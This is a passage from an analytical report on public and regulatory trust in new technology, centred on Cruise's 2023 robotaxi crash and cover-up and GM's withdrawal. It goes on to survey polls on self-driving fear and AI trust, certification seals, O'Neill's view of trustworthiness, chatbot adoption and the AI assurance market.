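### The Cruise crash

Cruise, the driverless taxi company controlled by General Motors, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. It later lost the confidence of its regulators, and then lost its business.

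On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street against the lights, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a sideways collision and did not detect that she was underneath. The car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Before then, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. Like Waymo's rule of keeping out of a bus's way, pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, but here it made the woman's injuries worse.

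Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told regulators. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors, but no regulators. Cruise (2024) published the lawyers' report in a filing with California's utilities commission.

Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and the company's leaders became preoccupied with correcting them. Soon after midnight, staff who did not yet know about the dragging drafted a note for journalists claiming that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved again, and by morning more than 100 employees had heard about it. But staff kept giving journalists the inaccurate account well into the afternoon, along with a video that ended just before the Cruise car hit her.

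That day Cruise also briefed the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's permit for driverless cars. Staff tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, and planned to answer any questions. Connection problems disrupted the video, the regulators didn't ask about the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the same video without interruption that afternoon and asked about the car's movement.

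Cruise also had to send NHTSA a written description of the crash, including what happened afterwards. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, the description left out the dragging, and Cruise did not correct it in a second report ten days after the crash. Cruise had, however, sent NHTSA the full video on the first day.

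The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and on 24 October suspended Cruise's driverless permit with immediate effect, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Three days later Cruise told NHTSA that it was stopping driverless service in all its cities to earn back public trust. It then recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. Its founder and chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and in December the company cut 24% of its workforce.

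Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. Cruise said it had breached the trust of "our regulators, the media, and the public", according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false record with intent to influence NHTSA's investigation. This admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion, although a company may accept wording in a settlement that it would dispute in court.

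The fines did Cruise far less harm than losing its permit. CarPro's *GM's Cruise Fined $2 Million for Falsifying Crash Records* puts the two federal penalties at a combined $2 million. Cruise first offered the state utilities commission $75,000 and later settled for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise lost $2.7 billion in 2023, according to Quartz's *General Motors Company (GM) reports earnings*, so all the fines together equalled about seven hours of that year's losses.

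### Why General Motors withdrew

On 10 December 2024, 14 months after the crash, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's driverless taxis. It cited growing competition and the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand the business, but did not mention the crash.

The software fault alone would probably not have ended Cruise's business. By early November 2023, the company had developed an update that would have kept the car still after the crash. Even if Cruise had been open about the crash, the DMV might still have suspended its permit, because it also objected to how the car had behaved. Nobody can say how long that suspension would have lasted.

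Withholding information made Cruise's recovery harder. It gave the DMV a second reason to suspend the company's permit, and Cruise had to explain why it had withheld the information before it could get the permit back. The concealment also led to the criminal charge and contributed to senior staff leaving.

The suspension ended Cruise's driverless service in its home city, and Cruise chose to stop elsewhere too. The company was recovering when GM withdrew. By late 2024, Cruise was running cars with safety drivers in Dallas and Houston and planning tests in California, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*.

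Cruise's costs were a problem before the crash. The suspension came in October 2023, so much of that year's loss was unrelated to it. In 2024, with fewer staff and almost no service, Cruise still lost $1.7 billion. GM had already invested about $10 billion and would have had to provide much more, according to *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development* (Panday, 2024). Some of the outside investors GM talked to were interested, but GM decided that the business would cost more than it wanted to spend. It expected to save over $1 billion a year by withdrawing, and its shares rose 2.7% on the day of the announcement. GM (2025) later recorded a $0.5 billion charge for the decision.

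Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint driverless venture, Argo AI, in October 2022, a year before the Cruise crash and without a similar scandal. Mathews (2024), in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*, counted Tesla as the only American carmaker still developing driverless taxis. Cost was therefore probably GM's main reason for giving up on Cruise. The crash and its aftermath added to that cost, because Cruise lost a year in which Waymo expanded.

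Cruise had to stop its driverless taxi service because regulators no longer trusted it. The evidence does not show that passengers had stopped booking rides. Regulators' confidence can matter commercially even if customers are content, because a driverless taxi company needs permission to use the roads. The British argument covers the confidence of consumers and the public but not that of regulators.

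### Waymo's growth and public fear

Waymo grew quickly after the Cruise crash, which suggests that the crash did not damage confidence in driverless cars generally. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in ten American cities less than two years later, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. Federal agencies were investigating how its cars behaved around school buses at the time. In September 2026, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, a record for the state, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

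Polls by the American Automobile Association (AAA) show that American drivers have little confidence in self-driving cars. The table gives the share who said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The figures come from Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* and KQAK's *AAA*.

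| Year of poll | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 63% |
| 2019 | More than 70% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Fear rose sharply in the 2023 poll, which AAA published in March, seven months before the Cruise crash. In the next poll it was two points lower, a change that could easily be chance in a poll of about 1,000 people. Fear might have fallen faster without the crash, but these figures are no evidence that the crash increased it.

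Over a longer period, U.S. drivers have become less comfortable with driverless taxis and privately owned driverless cars, but more comfortable with driverless trains, according to *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026). Their most common worry was malfunction, which supports the British government's focus on proper functioning. However, Waymo's good safety record has evidently not reassured most drivers.

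In the AAA's January 2025 poll, 53% of drivers said they would not ride in a self-driving vehicle at all, according to CarSifu's *Americans don't trust self-driving cars, says US survey*. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that only 13% would trust one, up from 9% the year before. But 13% of the roughly 240 million licensed drivers in the United States is about 31 million people, and Waymo can fill its cars with a small part of that group. At 500,000 rides a week, it would provide 26 million a year, about 0.2% of the 13.5 billion trips Uber completed worldwide in 2025.

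Nationwide distrust may matter more later, when a company needs customers from the reluctant majority or permission from a city whose voters object. More rides also don't guarantee a profit. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, so the company pays for those miles without earning a fare.

### Surveys of trust in AI

Attitudes to AI in general show a similar gap between trust and use. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, trust had fallen and use had risen.

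That trend conflicts with the idea that use depends on confidence. A comparison between countries fits the idea better, because people in emerging economies reported both more trust and more use than people in rich ones. But such a comparison cannot show that trust leads to use. People may come to trust a tool because they use it, or a younger population may be more likely both to trust AI and to use it.

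In late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in Britain for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. This is good evidence that the public wants regulation, but weaker evidence that regulation would increase use, because respondents were predicting their feelings about laws that did not exist, and people can feel more comfortable with a technology without using it more.

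The wording of these surveys differs too much to combine their results into a single measure of trust. A driver who is afraid to ride in a robotaxi may be happy to use a chatbot. Someone who worries that AI will mainly benefit the rich may not doubt that it works. Better testing could change only some of these attitudes.

### Labels, seals and Onora O'Neill

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 people about AI systems with and without a label showing that an auditor had approved them. The label increased people's trust in the systems and their willingness to use them, especially for high-stakes decisions. The researchers also interviewed 12 people and found that a label could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about performance.

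The scenarios were hypothetical, so the result shows only what people say they would do. It also reveals a danger, because the participants could not examine the systems and a careless auditor's label might have reassured them as much as a careful one's.

Something like this happened with websites. In *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites displaying a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The seal was easy to get, and it was worth most to companies that customers had reason to doubt.

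A certificate can do harm even if it contains some real information. Suppose 100 companies each sell 1,000 copies of a recruitment program, and 30 of the programs are unsafe. An assessor approves all 70 safe programs and 20 of the unsafe ones. Employers then buy twice as many copies of each approved program and stop buying the others, so sales of unsafe copies rise from 30,000 to 40,000.

| | Before certification | After certification |
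|---|---|---|
| Safe copies sold | 70,000 | 140,000 |
| Unsafe copies sold | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Unsafe share | 30% | 22% |

Each buyer is less likely to get an unsafe program, but employers now use 10,000 more unsafe copies. Whether the certificate has done good overall depends on how much the safe copies help and how much damage the unsafe ones do.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill explained in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC and in later talks why it is a mistake to aim simply for more trust. Trust is an attitude people have towards others, while trustworthiness is a quality of the person or organisation they are judging, so more trust includes trust in those who don't deserve it. O'Neill wants people to place trust well, which requires evidence of whether the other party is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

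On this view, somebody who refuses to ride in a car with no safety record is being sensible, and a government that tries to raise that person's confidence is solving the wrong problem. Cruise failed on competence, because its software could not handle a person under the car, and on honesty, because its managers let regulators believe that the car had simply stopped. A campaign to raise public confidence in September 2023 would have made people trust the company more just before it proved untrustworthy.

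### Chatbots that people use but don't trust

The best evidence against the British claim is the success of chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported 800 million weekly users by October 2025. Its annualised revenue reached $10 billion in June 2025, up from about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024. This growth came even though nobody had proven that chatbots gave reliable answers and much of the public said it did not trust AI.

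Mistakes probably do little harm in much everyday use of chatbots. Someone who asks for help with a birthday message can read the result before sending it, so confidence in the chatbot hardly matters. But many people evidently also use AI where they can't easily catch an error. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 66% of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without checking whether it was accurate, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

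AI use can also grow because people have little choice. Companies build chatbots into search engines and office software, and some employers expect staff to use them. A worker who drafts reports with a program she distrusts still counts as a user. Her distrust may matter commercially only when a better alternative appears.

Businesses have more reason to be cautious, since a bank or hospital has to answer for its mistakes. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport asked in 2022 how commercial customers could "confidently buy 'off the shelf' systems". Proof may matter most for sales to these customers. Even so, hospitals installed Epic's sepsis alarm without waiting for an independent test. Professional buyers may trust a familiar supplier, or a product that other hospitals have bought.

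Research also depends only loosely on sales. Investors often pay for research long before a product earns money, as GM did when it put billions into Cruise while most American drivers said they were afraid of self-driving cars. GM continued the research after it gave up on driverless taxis, merging Cruise's engineers with its own to work on driver assistance and, eventually, self-driving cars for private owners. Losing the taxi market changed what the engineers worked on and how much GM was willing to spend.

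### What buyers of AI assurance pay for

If proof has commercial value, companies should be willing to pay for it. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the British government estimated that 524 firms in the country sold AI assurance, meaning services that check AI systems or help others to check them, though only 84 specialised in it. The 524 firms together added about £1 billion a year to the economy.

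There is therefore demand for assurance, but the total does not show which services customers bought. Assurance includes both independent tests of finished products and advice on filling in compliance forms. Some customers may want to find faults, while others want a document to show a regulator or a client.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish an audit, which usually examines a system's results after release, from assurance, which also examines how people built and managed the system. They tried their assurance method on a large company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing support, and also consulted six experts. The method found problems specific to each system, but the researchers did not try to measure whether better development processes lead to better results, which would take long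 studies across many fields.

Buyers also struggle to judge the assessors. Kim and colleagues note that training and accreditation for AI auditors are still at an early stage. They favour assessors from outside the team that builds and runs a system, to reduce conflicts of interest. But an outside assessor whom the company chooses and pays still has a reason to please it.

New York City tried to create demand by law. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found published audits from only 18. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. Employers could also have published audits voluntarily to reassure applicants, but hardly any thought it worthwhile.
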